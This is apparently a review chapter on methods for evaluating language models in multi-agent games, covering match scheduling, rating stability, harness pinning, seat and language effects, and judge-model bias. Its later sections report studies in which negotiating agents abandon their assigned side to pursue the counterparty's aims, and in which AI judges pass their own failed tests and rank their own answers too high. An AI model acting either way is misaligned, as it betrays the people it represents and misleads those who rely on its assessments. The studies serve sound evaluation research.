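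3. Up to q = 0.95, the full target stands. Above that, the scheduler multiplies it by 1 − x³, where x rises from 0 to 1 as q goes from 0.95 to 1. A target of 100 episodes falls to 78 at q = 0.98 and to 48 at q = 0.99.
4. The scheduler requests as many new episodes as the pair still lacks. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again and testing resumes.

A new model starts with the full target number of episodes against every model still in the schedule. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their maximum number of episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. The scheduler played 61.7% fewer episodes than the 384,200 the full targets required. Plomecka and colleagues set those targets by judgement, not calculation, and higher targets would have made the saving from the same method look larger.

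The 61.7% also contains a counting error, which they report. Word Association and the Coin Game pit two players against two, with one model filling both seats of a team. The scheduler compared each player on one team with each player on the other, so it entered every episode four times. The copies add no information, but the formula treats them as independent results and roughly halves the standard error. A lead of one standard error (q = 0.84) then looks like a lead of two (q = 0.98), and the scheduler stops too early.

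In the eight unaffected games, the saving was 61.9%. If every scheduled pair in the two team games had played its full target, the overall saving would have been 53.3%, so the corrected figure must be between 53.3% and 61.7%. Plomecka and colleagues estimate 58.9%. The leaderboard counts each episode once, so the error affected the amount of data for the team games but did not give their results extra weight.

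### Does early stopping change the ranking?

To find out, we need results from the matches that the scheduler would have skipped. An earlier Game Arena chess tournament includes them because each of the 153 pairs of its 18 models played 40 games, 6,120 in total. Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on these records 200 times. Whenever it selected a match, they used the pair's next recorded games, taken in random order.

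| | Scheduler | Same number of games, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Games used | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Replays with the same top five | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical error of a rating (Elo) | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The scheduler reproduced the order better than an even spread of matches did, but its ratings were no more accurate. It also didn't help identify the best model. In the full tournament, the top two models were only 6.7 points apart, with a 95% interval from −62 to +67, so the result doesn't show which was better. An even spread put the runner-up first in 47% of the replays, which is close to chance. The scheduler put it first in 77.5%, which suggests that its choice of matches favoured that model.

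This test covers one game, and the scheduler drew on the same games that make up the reference ranking. Simulations avoid the second problem because the models' true strengths are known. With 40 simulated models, the scheduler put 97.7% of the pairs in the right order using 7,820 games, while a full tournament got 98.6% with 31,200. Stopping early loses little accuracy if the goal is an overall order. An evaluator who cares about one pair would do better to have those two models play more games.

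### One number for ten games

Plomecka and colleagues compute the overall leaderboard by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the results of all ten games. They weight each result by 1/N, where N is the number of results in that game, so that all games count equally even though Poker and Bargaining supply 40% of the episodes.

They estimate the error margins with a *bootstrap*. For each ordered pair in each game, they draw a new set of episodes from the recorded ones. The new set is the same size, but some episodes appear more than once and others not at all. They then fit the ratings again. After 500 repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. The intervals are about 14 points wide on average, and Carbon's runs from 416 to 432. Of the 741 pairs of models, 691 are clearly separated, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking are, so a model's exact place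 in the middle of the table means little.

The top of the ranking is more stable. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, and the same four models took the top four places in five of them. Those models also kept the top four places whichever single game was left out.

A model with a narrow interval around its overall rating can still perform very differently from game to game. Carbon is first in six of the nine games it played, second in two, and last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes. It used more than twice as many tokens per turn there as any other model, so a technical problem is possible. The bootstrap does not reveal any of this, because it only estimates how much the rating would vary with other episodes from the same match-ups.

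### How the pool shapes the ratings

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If all three pairs play equally often, every model wins half its games, and all three get the same rating. Now an identical copy of B joins the pool and plays evenly against the original. A wins 80% of its games against each B and 20% against C, an average of 60%. The Bs average 50%, and C averages 40%.

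A now ranks first, although no model has changed. The fitted ratings put it 53 Elo points ahead of B and 106 ahead of C. A 106-point gap implies that A should score 65% against C, but it actually scores 20%.

Near-copies are common in real pools, since companies release models in families. OpenAI made 14 of the 39 models in Game Arena and Anthropic made 12. It is harder to say how common cycles are. In Spyfall, Qwen3-30B had the higher rating but won just under 47% of its 600 games against Gemma. The 95% interval is about ±4 percentage points, so this reversal may be due to chance. In Agent Island, where jurors favoured finalists from their own provider, adding one company's models to the pool would help that company's other models even without a cycle.

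A model's Game Arena rating can change when the pool of models changes. Between the first release, with 23 models, and the November ranking, GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 243.3 to 221.8, although neither model nor its harness had changed. The two intervals for GPT-5.5 don't overlap. The order was much more stable than the ratings. Among the 15 models that stayed the same, only 2 of 105 pairs changed places. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of these 15 constant from one release to the next, which stops the whole scale from drifting, but individual ratings can still change.

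The choice of matches has a similar effect. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model from the pool and returning it as a newcomer. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, about as much as Carbon's lead over Argon. Replacing the random results with their expected values hardly changed this, so luck was not the cause. The simulated scheduler abandoned lopsided matches sooner than the real one had, which pulled the strong newcomers towards the middle. A model that is far stronger in some games than in others has no single correct rating, and its rating depends on which matches it plays most.

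One way to keep scores stable is to use a frozen pool of opponents, such as MG-Ref from *MINDGAMES*. If every new model plays only those opponents, adding it can't change any other model's score, and results from different months are measured against the same standard.

A frozen pool of opponents keeps ratings stable, but somebody has to keep the old agents running exactly as they were, and developers can study the opponents and train against them. The pool also becomes less able to distinguish between models as they improve. To tell a model that beats the pool 95% of the time from one that beats it 97% of the time, an evaluator would need more than 700 games for each. The rankings also continue to depend on the original choice of opponents. A frozen pool that consisted only of B would always rank A far above C, even though C usually beats A. It therefore makes sense to report results against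 each reference opponent as well as the average.

### What to pin and what to publish

Another evaluator can check a ranking only if it is clear what produced it. Plomecka and colleagues tie each release to fixed versions of the games, models, prompts, parsers and scoring rules, and to random seeds where these are available. A usable record contains at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
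|---|---|
| Model | The exact identifier sent to the provider, the dates of the runs, the sampling temperature and the reasoning setting |
| Prompts | The full text for each role and language, including retry messages |
| Parser and tools | The code and its version, with all time and token limits |
| Rules | The referee's code, the payoffs and the treatment of invalid moves |
| Seeds and schedule | The seed of each episode, who sat where, which pairs played, and when testing stopped |
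| Logs | Every observation, raw reply, parsed action and payoff, including those of failed episodes |

The harness needs as much care as the model, because changing it can shift ratings. In September 2026, eight Game Arena models got a new harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose the most, from 45.6 to 146.9. The growth of the pool may explain part of these increases, but no model that kept its harness moved by more than 27 points. Plomecka and colleagues treat a model with a new harness as a new entry, so that old and new results don't mix.

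A model's name in a paper may not be enough to identify the model. Xie and colleagues list the identifiers they used, which show that "Gemini-3 Pro" and "Gemini-3 Deep Think" are the same underlying model with different reasoning settings. For Claude Opus 4.5, they requested a version with a date in its name. For two other models, they used the identifiers "grok-4" and "deepseek-chat", and readers can't tell from these which version answered.

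Complete logs let others correct mistakes without running new games. Xie and colleagues record the seed, the public history, each message, action and stated reason, and all payoffs. With records like these, a reader can remove forfeits, fit a different rating model, or count a team episode once instead of four times.

Even a complete record of a run doesn't make a hosted model's results repeatable. A seed fixes the cards but usually not the model's replies. The provider can also change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or default amount of reasoning without changing the model's name. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by running open-weight models on their own machines, as Mammadli and colleagues did with all ten of theirs. With a hosted model, they can only watch for changes, for example by having it play the same set of games against a locally stored opponent every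 month. They would need about 240 games each month to measure a change in its win rate to within nine percentage points, and they could easily miss smaller changes.

If a provider withdraws a model, new models can't play it. Game Arena has a mild version of this problem. Its operators stopped scheduling six older models in October 2026, so 293 combinations of a model pair and a game remain unplayed. The older models keep their ratings, but in those games they can be compared with newer models only through opponents that both have played.

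## Experiments that change one part of the protocol

The ratings of eight Game Arena models rose after a change of harness, but they don't show which part of the harness caused the rise. An experiment can isolate a cause if the evaluator keeps the models and the task fixed and changes one condition, such as the opponent's name, the order of moves or the language of the rules. If the results change, a fair comparison has to hold that condition constant or balance it across models. Changing only one condition is hard, because even adding a name usually means rewriting a sentence.

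### Naming the opponent

Li and colleagues' fairness condition requires anonymity. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, measured how naming the opponent affects cooperation. Their prompts described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the name of the model being prompted. In the second case GPT-4o, for example, was told it would play GPT-4o. The name was deliberately false, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3-235B.

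The game was a two-player public goods game of 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and the program multiplied the common pot by 1.6 and split it evenly. For each point contributed, the giver therefore got back 0.8 points, losing 0.2, and the partner gained 0.8. Each player's prompt also included an instruction to put the common good first, an instruction to put its own payoff first, or neither, which made nine combinations per pair of models. Long and Teplica ran each combination 100 times with the name and 100 times without it.

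They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, no longer restating the rules and the opponent's identity every round or asking for reasoning before each move. The table shows how much naming the opponent changed a model's contribution, in points per round. Each figure averages the published results over the partner's three possible instructions.

| Model | Common good, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | No goal, study 1 | No goal, study 2 | Own payoff, study 1 | Own payoff, study 2 |
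|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.1 |

The largest single change in the first study was 4.2 points, when Qwen3 had the selfish instruction and Llama the cooperative one. A change of that size can easily reverse a ranking, because if only one player gives four more points per round, it falls 80 points further behind its partner over the game. For comparison, two full cooperators earn 320 points each.

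In the second study, the average size of a change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and the largest was 1.3. Long and Teplica conclude that the effect carried over in a weaker form. But the direction of the change was the same in only 22 of the 36 cases, and chance would give 18 on average. Names could still matter in the second study, but a name's effect in the first study did not reliably predict its effect in the second.

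Long and Teplica suspect that the missing reminders explain the drop, since seeing the opponent's name every round may have made the models wary. In one game, Sonnet 4 complained in its reasoning about the seventh reminder in a row, but such remarks were rare. Asking for reasoning could also have strengthened the effect by prompting the models to draw conclusions from the name, and some did write that both players had similar reasoning abilities. Because all three changes were made at once, the results can't separate these explanations. Separating them would take eight versions of the experiment, one for each combination of old or new wording, reminders or none, and reasoning or none.

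The wording of the prompts may well explain the rise in giving, because the prompts differed in more than the name. According to the paper's main text, the first study's selfish prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, both with and without the opponent's name. But in the full prompts in the appendix, the version with the name lacks that instruction. If that version was the one used, the experiment compared selfish players with players who had no goal, and the latter would be expected to give more. The second study's prompts do contain the instruction, and the rise disappeared in that study. In the first study's cooperative prompts, the instruction moved from the first sentence to the second when the name was added.

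The cleanest comparison is the one in which neither player had a goal. In the first study, those prompts differed only in how they described the opponent, and contributions rose by just 0.1 to 0.5 points. The comparison was less clean in the second study because the prompt without the name used the words "against" and "opponent", while the prompt with the name described playing "with" somebody.

Some of the changes were probably reactions to the other player. Across the nine combinations in the first study, Llama's changes correlate at 0.97 with Qwen3's, though they seem to follow no pattern when sorted by Llama's own instructions. Qwen3's contributions already differed by two to three points in the first round, before either player had seen a move, while Llama's did not. Llama was therefore most likely responding to changes in Qwen3's generosity. A label given to both players can thus change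 one model's score mainly through its effect on the other.

The models may also not have understood that they were supposedly facing themselves. The prompts never told a model its own name, and Sonnet 4 once took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" to mean that it was playing another AI. A third condition that named a different model would show whether the model's own name has any special effect.

In a further study, four real copies of the same model played together for 50 games per condition. A cooperative Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named its partners, whereas naming the partner had mostly lowered its contributions in the two-player studies. GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

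Neutral IDs are still worth using because they take no extra effort and remove the effect of the name, whatever its direction. Models can still infer things about the others, and voters in Agent Island favoured their own provider's finalists even when the labels were meaningless. Anonymity also doesn't remove the effects of the rest of the prompt. Evaluators who want to report how cooperative a model is should run several paraphrases of the rules and give the spread, because a difference found with one wording may reverse with another.

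### Who moves first

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, had 12 models play a tower-defence game, a card battle and a turn-based duel, with every pairing in both move orders. For most models, the win rate when moving first was within about five percentage points of the win rate when moving second. Three models stood out:

| Model | Win rate moving first minus win rate moving second |
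|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | +13.2 points |
| Qwen-Max | −16.7 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | −21.7 points |

ChatGPT-4o won roughly 60% of its games overall, so a gap of about 22 percentage points implies that it won about 49% when it moved first and 71% when it moved second. It would have looked mediocre if it had always moved first and excellent if it had always moved second.

Yuan and colleagues give no error margins, but their published totals imply about 360 rounds per model, or 180 in each order. If the rounds were independent, the 95% margin for the difference between the two orders would be about ±10 points. The true margin is wider, because the models played series of five rounds and could revise their strategy after each round. ChatGPT-4o's disadvantage when moving first is therefore probably real, Gemini-2-Flash's advantage could be chance, and the other models' small gaps are not evidence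 of an effect. But if two of these effects are real and go in opposite directions, an evaluator can't correct for turn order by subtracting the same bonus from every first mover.

In other games the advantage belongs mostly to the seat. The first player's 61.6% share of wins in Dark Hex, which Plomecka and colleagues cite from Kaggle, converts to

400 · log₁₀(0.616 / 0.384) ≈ 82 Elo points

With 2,424 games, the 95% interval runs from about 68 to 96 points, so moving first in Dark Hex gives a larger advantage than the 63 points between the two best models on Game Arena's overall leaderboard. The advantage is probably even larger between equally strong players. When one model is much better than the other, who moves first hardly affects the result, and including such games pulls the first player's average win rate towards 50%.

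Game Arena's *mirrored match* corrects for most of the effect of seat order by playing two games with the same seed and swapping seats between them. Suppose A is 40 points stronger than B in Dark Hex. If A always moves first, its effective lead is 122 points and it should win 67% of the games. If it always moves second, it is effectively 42 points behind, should win 44%, and looks like the weaker model. Averaged over both seats, A should win 55.4%, close to the 55.7% it would win if the seat made no difference.

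The shared seed cancels the luck of the deal within each pair of games, instead of only over many games. When Plomecka and colleagues accounted for this pairing, the error margins shrank by 12% in Bargaining and 10% in Poker. Without accounting for it, an evaluator would need about 28% more episodes in Bargaining and 23% more in Poker for the same precision. The benefit disappears if only one game of a pair is played, so their scheduler keeps the other game in its queue even when the ranking of the two models already looks settled.

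They also simulated a tournament of 30 models in which the first seat was worth 60 points and some games ended in draws. With mirrored matches, the final ranking correlated at 0.992 with the models' true strengths, the same as in a simulation without a seat advantage or draws. This confirms that mirroring corrects for a seat advantage that is equal for every model.

Mirroring averages over an effect that differs between models rather than removing it. If one model wins 70% of its games moving first and 50% moving second, and another has the reverse record, both score 60%. But a user who always needs the model to open a negotiation should prefer the first model. Reporting results by seat preserves this information and requires no extra games.

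In a mirrored match, the shared seed fixes only the cards or the starting position, not the text that the models generate, so the two games can diverge after the first move. In a game with six seats, exchanging two players leaves the other four where they were, so the evaluator has to rotate everyone through all the roles. Mirrored matches can't remove the effect of exchanging partners in joint work such as code review, however many are run.

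### The same game in another language

The names of the pieces can affect play too. In Yuan and colleagues' tower-defence game, the rules called the defending units soldiers, but several models wrote about "peashooters", which come from the commercial game *Plants vs. Zombies*. The models were apparently relying on what they had learned about that game instead of the rules they were given, and Yuan and colleagues redesigned their game to remove such cues.

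Translating the rules changes all the words at once. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play each other, each reading the game in a different language. The board, cards, numbers and permitted actions stayed the same. Both copies have the same weights, so they should win equally often unless the language affects how well they play.

The experiment covered six games, eight languages and three small open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters). Native speakers checked the translations. The models played 400 games for each pair of languages in each seating, for a total of 518,400. A language's margin is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games, so it lies between −1 and +1. Without draws, a margin of 0.2 means the copy using that language won 60% of its games.

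The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst language, after averaging each language's margin over all its opponents:

| Game | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

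English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. The gaps in Colonel Blotto were very large for a game that requires little language. Some of these differences may reflect formatting rather than strategy, since the rate of invalid moves also varied by language and a player who failed to correct an invalid move lost the game.

The cause is easier to see in Nim, where a known calculation finds the best move in every position. Qwen3 and Ministral 3 mentioned this calculation much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and they also won less often. Most of the mentions in those two languages came from games in which the model had switched to Latin script partway through its reasoning. The models had evidently learned the calculation but could not reliably use it in every language.

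Cheng and colleagues then separated the language of the game from the language of the reasoning. Gemma's weakest language in tic-tac-toe was German, with a margin of −0.22. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20, close to the +0.25 it reached entirely in English. So the main obstacle in tic-tac-toe was reasoning in German, not reading the rules in German. In SimpleTak, a game about connecting two sides of a board, the same change closed about 60% of the gap. In Kuhn poker it closed at most 49%, but the gap there was only about 0.05, too small for the percentage to mean much.

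These results come from small models, and Cheng and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently. The much larger models in the multilingual version of Clembench also scored differently from language to language, but unchecked translations were a likely cause there. Cheng and colleagues' design is better at ruling out translation problems, and it also keeps the opponent's strength constant. A model's average ability doesn't predict how stable it is across languages. Gemma had the lowest average on Global MMLU, a multilingual question set (49.9%, against 61.9% for Qwen3), but also the smallest average gap between languages (0.28 against 0.54). A comparison of two models only in English may therefore not hold for users who write in Hebrew.

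### Staying in a role

Everything so far assumes that a model given a role plays it. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in negotiations between a customer agent and a seller agent over hotel bookings, car sales or supply contracts. Each agent had private instructions and tools, and saw only the other's messages. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package to the hotel agent, which accepted it. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term *echoing* for cases where an agent drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's language or aims.

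The experiments covered more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations, pairing each of 22 versions of the customer agent with each of three sellers. GPT-4o judged from each completed conversation whether an agent had echoed. The rate depended heavily on the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, whichever product was for sale. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of the car sales but only 17% of the supply negotiations, and GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. Size wasn't decisive, since the small Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5%, echoed less often than many larger models.

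The judge agreed with human readers on 91.1% of a sample of 150 conversations. That is accurate enough to establish that Gemini 2.5 Flash has a problem, but not to rank models with rates of 5% and 10%, because the judge's error rate is about as large as those rates.

Three conditions that might have prevented echoing had limited effect:

- Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and models without reasoning in 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference.
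- Telling the customer agent explicitly that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue helped some models but left Gemini 2.5 Flash at a high rate.
- In a medical consultation, where patient and doctor want the same thing, echoing was rarer for most models but reached 30% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues report that it became more likely as a conversation went on. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions: they rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around the third or fourth turn. A test that stops after two or three exchanges would miss most cases. A test that only checks whether the agents reached a deal would miss all of them, because every conversation in the analysis had ended in one. (About 93% of all runs did.)

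The most effective remedy was to have each agent fill in two fields, one stating its role and one containing its message, and to forward only the message. With this format, echoing occurred in about 9% of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested it only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine it with tools. The 9% figure therefore excludes the model that echoed most and does not represent a fall from 70%. Reminding agents of their role every few turns worked less well and led to disordered conversations.

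### Why roles might slip

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, propose that the way a program stores the conversation feeds the problem. Chat models learn from transcripts with two labels, one for the user and one for the assistant. In a conversation between two models, the same message is the speaker's own words for one of them and the partner's words for the other. If the program gives both the same transcript, a loop may develop:

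1. The customer agent reads a history in which some of the seller's messages look like its own.
2. It continues in the style of those messages and writes something a seller would write.
3. That message enters the history, which now contains an example of the customer acting as a seller.
4. Both agents condition their next messages on this history, so another slip becomes more likely.

Luo and Laban's remedy is to record who said what under neutral names and then relabel the history for each agent, marking its own messages as "self" and the others as "partner". They compared this with a standard shared history in conversations of up to 20 messages, with the same models and assigned personalities. Relabelling eliminated echoing, according to human checks. It also reduced drift, which they measured by asking an agent the same questions about its concerns and feelings before and during the conversation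 and comparing the answers.

The comparison is good evidence that labels matter, but it doesn't test the loop. To test that, an evaluator could insert one out-of-role message into an otherwise normal conversation and see whether more slips follow than after a harmless message. Bad labels probably aren't the whole explanation either, because many agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment echoed even though each had its own version of the history. The researchers suspect that training contributes. Agents playing customers echoed more often than those playing sellers, and models may have had more practice at representing a business than at being its customer.

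### What a role-swap score captures

Performing well in a role and staying in it are separate abilities. A model can bargain well as the buyer for six turns and then start arguing for the seller, while another stays in the buyer's role throughout but pays too much. A role swap compares average payoffs in each role, so it measures performance and detects a lapse only if the lapse changes the payoff. Even then, the opponent's gain from the lapse may be mistaken for skill.

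Suppose that two models, A and B, bargain over 100 points and normally split them evenly. B has one weakness: as a buyer, it echoes the seller in four episodes out of ten and then settles for 20 points. The averages after a role swap are:

| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 62 |
| Model B | 38 | 50 |

Both models sell equally well, but A appears to be better by 12 points. All of its extra points come from episodes in which its buyer changed sides. Similarly, the mafia in Secret Mafia won when a villager's vote was unreadable. The difference would disappear if both models sold to the same third buyer. To measure how well models keep their roles, the evaluator has to record the share of episodes in which each model drops its role, which role it was playing and the turn at which it happened. The episodes also have to be long enough for models to drop their roles.

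## Tests of the judge model

Recording when a negotiating model drops its role requires reading the transcript, and Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this. Many interaction tasks need such a judge model, including some that are less open-ended than editing an essay. Even when code can check the result, the result may leave out what matters. For example, an agent that refunds an angry customer in its first reply has closed the complaint but may never have found out what went wrong. People could grade such conduct, but this would be expensive for tens of thousands of dialogues.

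### How a judge's errors reach the ranking

If a judge gives every model one extra point, the ranking doesn't change, and the effect of random errors shrinks with more episodes. Errors that depend on which model's work the judge is reading distort the ranking, and running more episodes doesn't remove them.

*Position bias* is a preference for the output shown in a particular place, such as first. Evaluators can cancel most of it by showing each pair in both orders. *Length bias* is a tendency to score longer output higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Self-preference is harder to measure than either, because a model's own output may really be better. Suppose that each score is the answer's quality q plus, for the judge's own answer only, a bias b:

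score of its own answer = q_own + b

score of the rival's answer = q_rival

When a judge model scores its own answer and a rival's, the gap between the scores is (q_own − q_rival) + b, where q is the quality of an answer and b is the judge's bias toward its own. If the judge gives itself 8 and the rival 6, its answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and the bias two points. Collecting more of these scores doesn't help, because they only ever show the sum of the quality difference and the bias. A strong model may usually prefer its own answers because they are better.

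If a second judge scores the same answer, subtracting one score from the other cancels q_own and leaves the difference between the two judges' errors. That difference may come from the second judge's error rather than the first's. To find a particular judge's bias, an evaluator needs an independent measure of quality, such as test results or expert ratings.

### Passing what has failed

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used such a measure in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models judged one another's output and their own against a rubric, a list of criteria that an output either meets or fails. Code can check the criteria, which are instructions such as "no commas" in IFEval and hidden tests in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

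The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. They divided each judge's rate for its own output by its rate for unrelated models' output, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, six of the twelve judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed test when the program was their own. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On IFEval, all but one of the ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1 (1.08 and 1.30).

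GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because the denominator is tiny. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts correct, and it rarely passed other models' faulty programs. The rest may be favouritism, but it may also be that GPT-5 misses its own errors, since an error it overlooks while writing a program will probably escape it again while reading it. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard for the twelve judges together, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. That rules out programs that are hard for everyone as the explanation, but not errors that GPT-5 in particular misses. The model gets undeserved credit in the ranking whatever the cause, but an instruction to be impartial won't help if the judge is overlooking errors.

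The third test used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations whose criteria include matters of opinion such as tone. Code can't check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers nearly 11 points out of 100 higher than the vote did, and GPT-5 scored its own between 4 and 5 points higher. Gemma 3 4B also made a large error in judging another model, scoring GPT-5's answers 12.5 points too low. These figures measure distance from a panel's opinion, so they are weaker evidence than the test results.

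### Judges of dialogue

In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models handle complaints from a simulated customer who revealed the problem gradually. A judge scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it ran the process and how suitable the remedy was. Four models judged the same dialogues. The researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale and compared each judge's scores with the average of the other three.

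Every judge favoured its own model, by 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's advantage is largely due to Llama, which marked GPT-5's dialogues down by 0.22 and so made any other judge's scores for them look high by comparison. Without Llama, the published averages imply an advantage of only about 0.02 for GPT-5, compared with about 0.10 for DeepSeek and 0.24 for Qwen. GPT-5 did not favour its whole family, since it scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 below the other judges' average.

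These preferences were too small to change the ranking much. All four judges ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, and the only models to change places were Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were close together.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, found much larger effects. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

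| Model | Place from its own judge | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

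If Sol were the only judge, it would look like one of the best models, but the other judges rank it in the middle. Opus's 0.97 is hard to compare with the other models' figures because the other judges already ranked its answers around second. Opus raised them by about one place, which was about as far as they could rise.

The physicians' review is unfinished, so the study has no outside measure of quality yet. Even without one, the judges must have ranked their own answers too high on average. Any ranking of eight answers uses each place from 1 to 8 once, so the average place is 4.5, but the judges put their own answers at 3.43 on average. That is about 1.07 places too high, whatever the true order is. The physicians' review is still needed to show which judges overrated their own answers.

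Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 consultations in which the eight models played the physician. Mistral Small, which was neither a competitor nor a judge, played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Self-preference was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, and showed no clear trend with conversation length (p = 0.17). The effect may be smaller because the same patient model wrote half of every conversation, but the tasks differ in too many ways to tell.

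The consultations also show that raw win rates are a poor measure of bias. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own conversation above 72.6% of its rivals' after two turns and above only 29.9% after eight. The rate dropped because its conversations had fallen from first to last in the overall ranking, but it still placed them about half a place higher than the other judges did.

### A check that found nothing

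Xie and colleagues found no statistically significant favouritism toward a model family in M3-Bench, their suite of 24 games, though they don't report the size of the effect. The judge's task may partly explain why this result differs from those of the other studies. Rules score the players' behaviour, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, only extracts features from the text. It labels each message with one of 15 types, such as a promise or a threat, and rates how far a player's stated reasons show features such as an intent to deceive. It must quote its evidence, and the researchers combine five runs per record. Deciding whether a message is a threat is less subjective than deciding whether it is good. But Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on fully objective criteria, so the judge's task can't be the whole explanation.

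The check may also have been too small. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only Anthropic model among the 11 players, so any favouritism by the main judge could appear only in that model's scores. Three experts annotated 200 episodes for comparison with the judge. If the favouritism check used the same episodes, about 18 came from each model, and it could easily have missed an effect as large as those in the complaint study. The result is compatible with either no favouritism or a moderate amount.

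### Authorship labels

One precaution is to hide from the judge which model wrote each text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judge is told. To get material without personal style, they had ten models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made, one-sentence story ingredients, 30 times. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

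When the selections were unlabeled, seven of the ten judges scored their own higher than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections among the best, so its higher scores for itself were mostly justified. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

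They then labelled selections that a judge had scored about equally as either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher than those with the other label, regardless of whether the label was true. Six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the latter. The effect recurred with research proposals that an outside model had first rewritten in a uniform style, but not on every criterion. The "own" label raised the score for novelty by 0.24 on a ten-point scale and lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

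In the medical study, by contrast, showing the names of all eight models slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. The results may differ because the studies used different labels. The label "your own" directly identifies the judge's answer, but a model name does so only if the judge can recognize the name as its own, a problem that also arose in Long and Teplica's naming experiment. Some rivals may also have benefited from their names' reputations.

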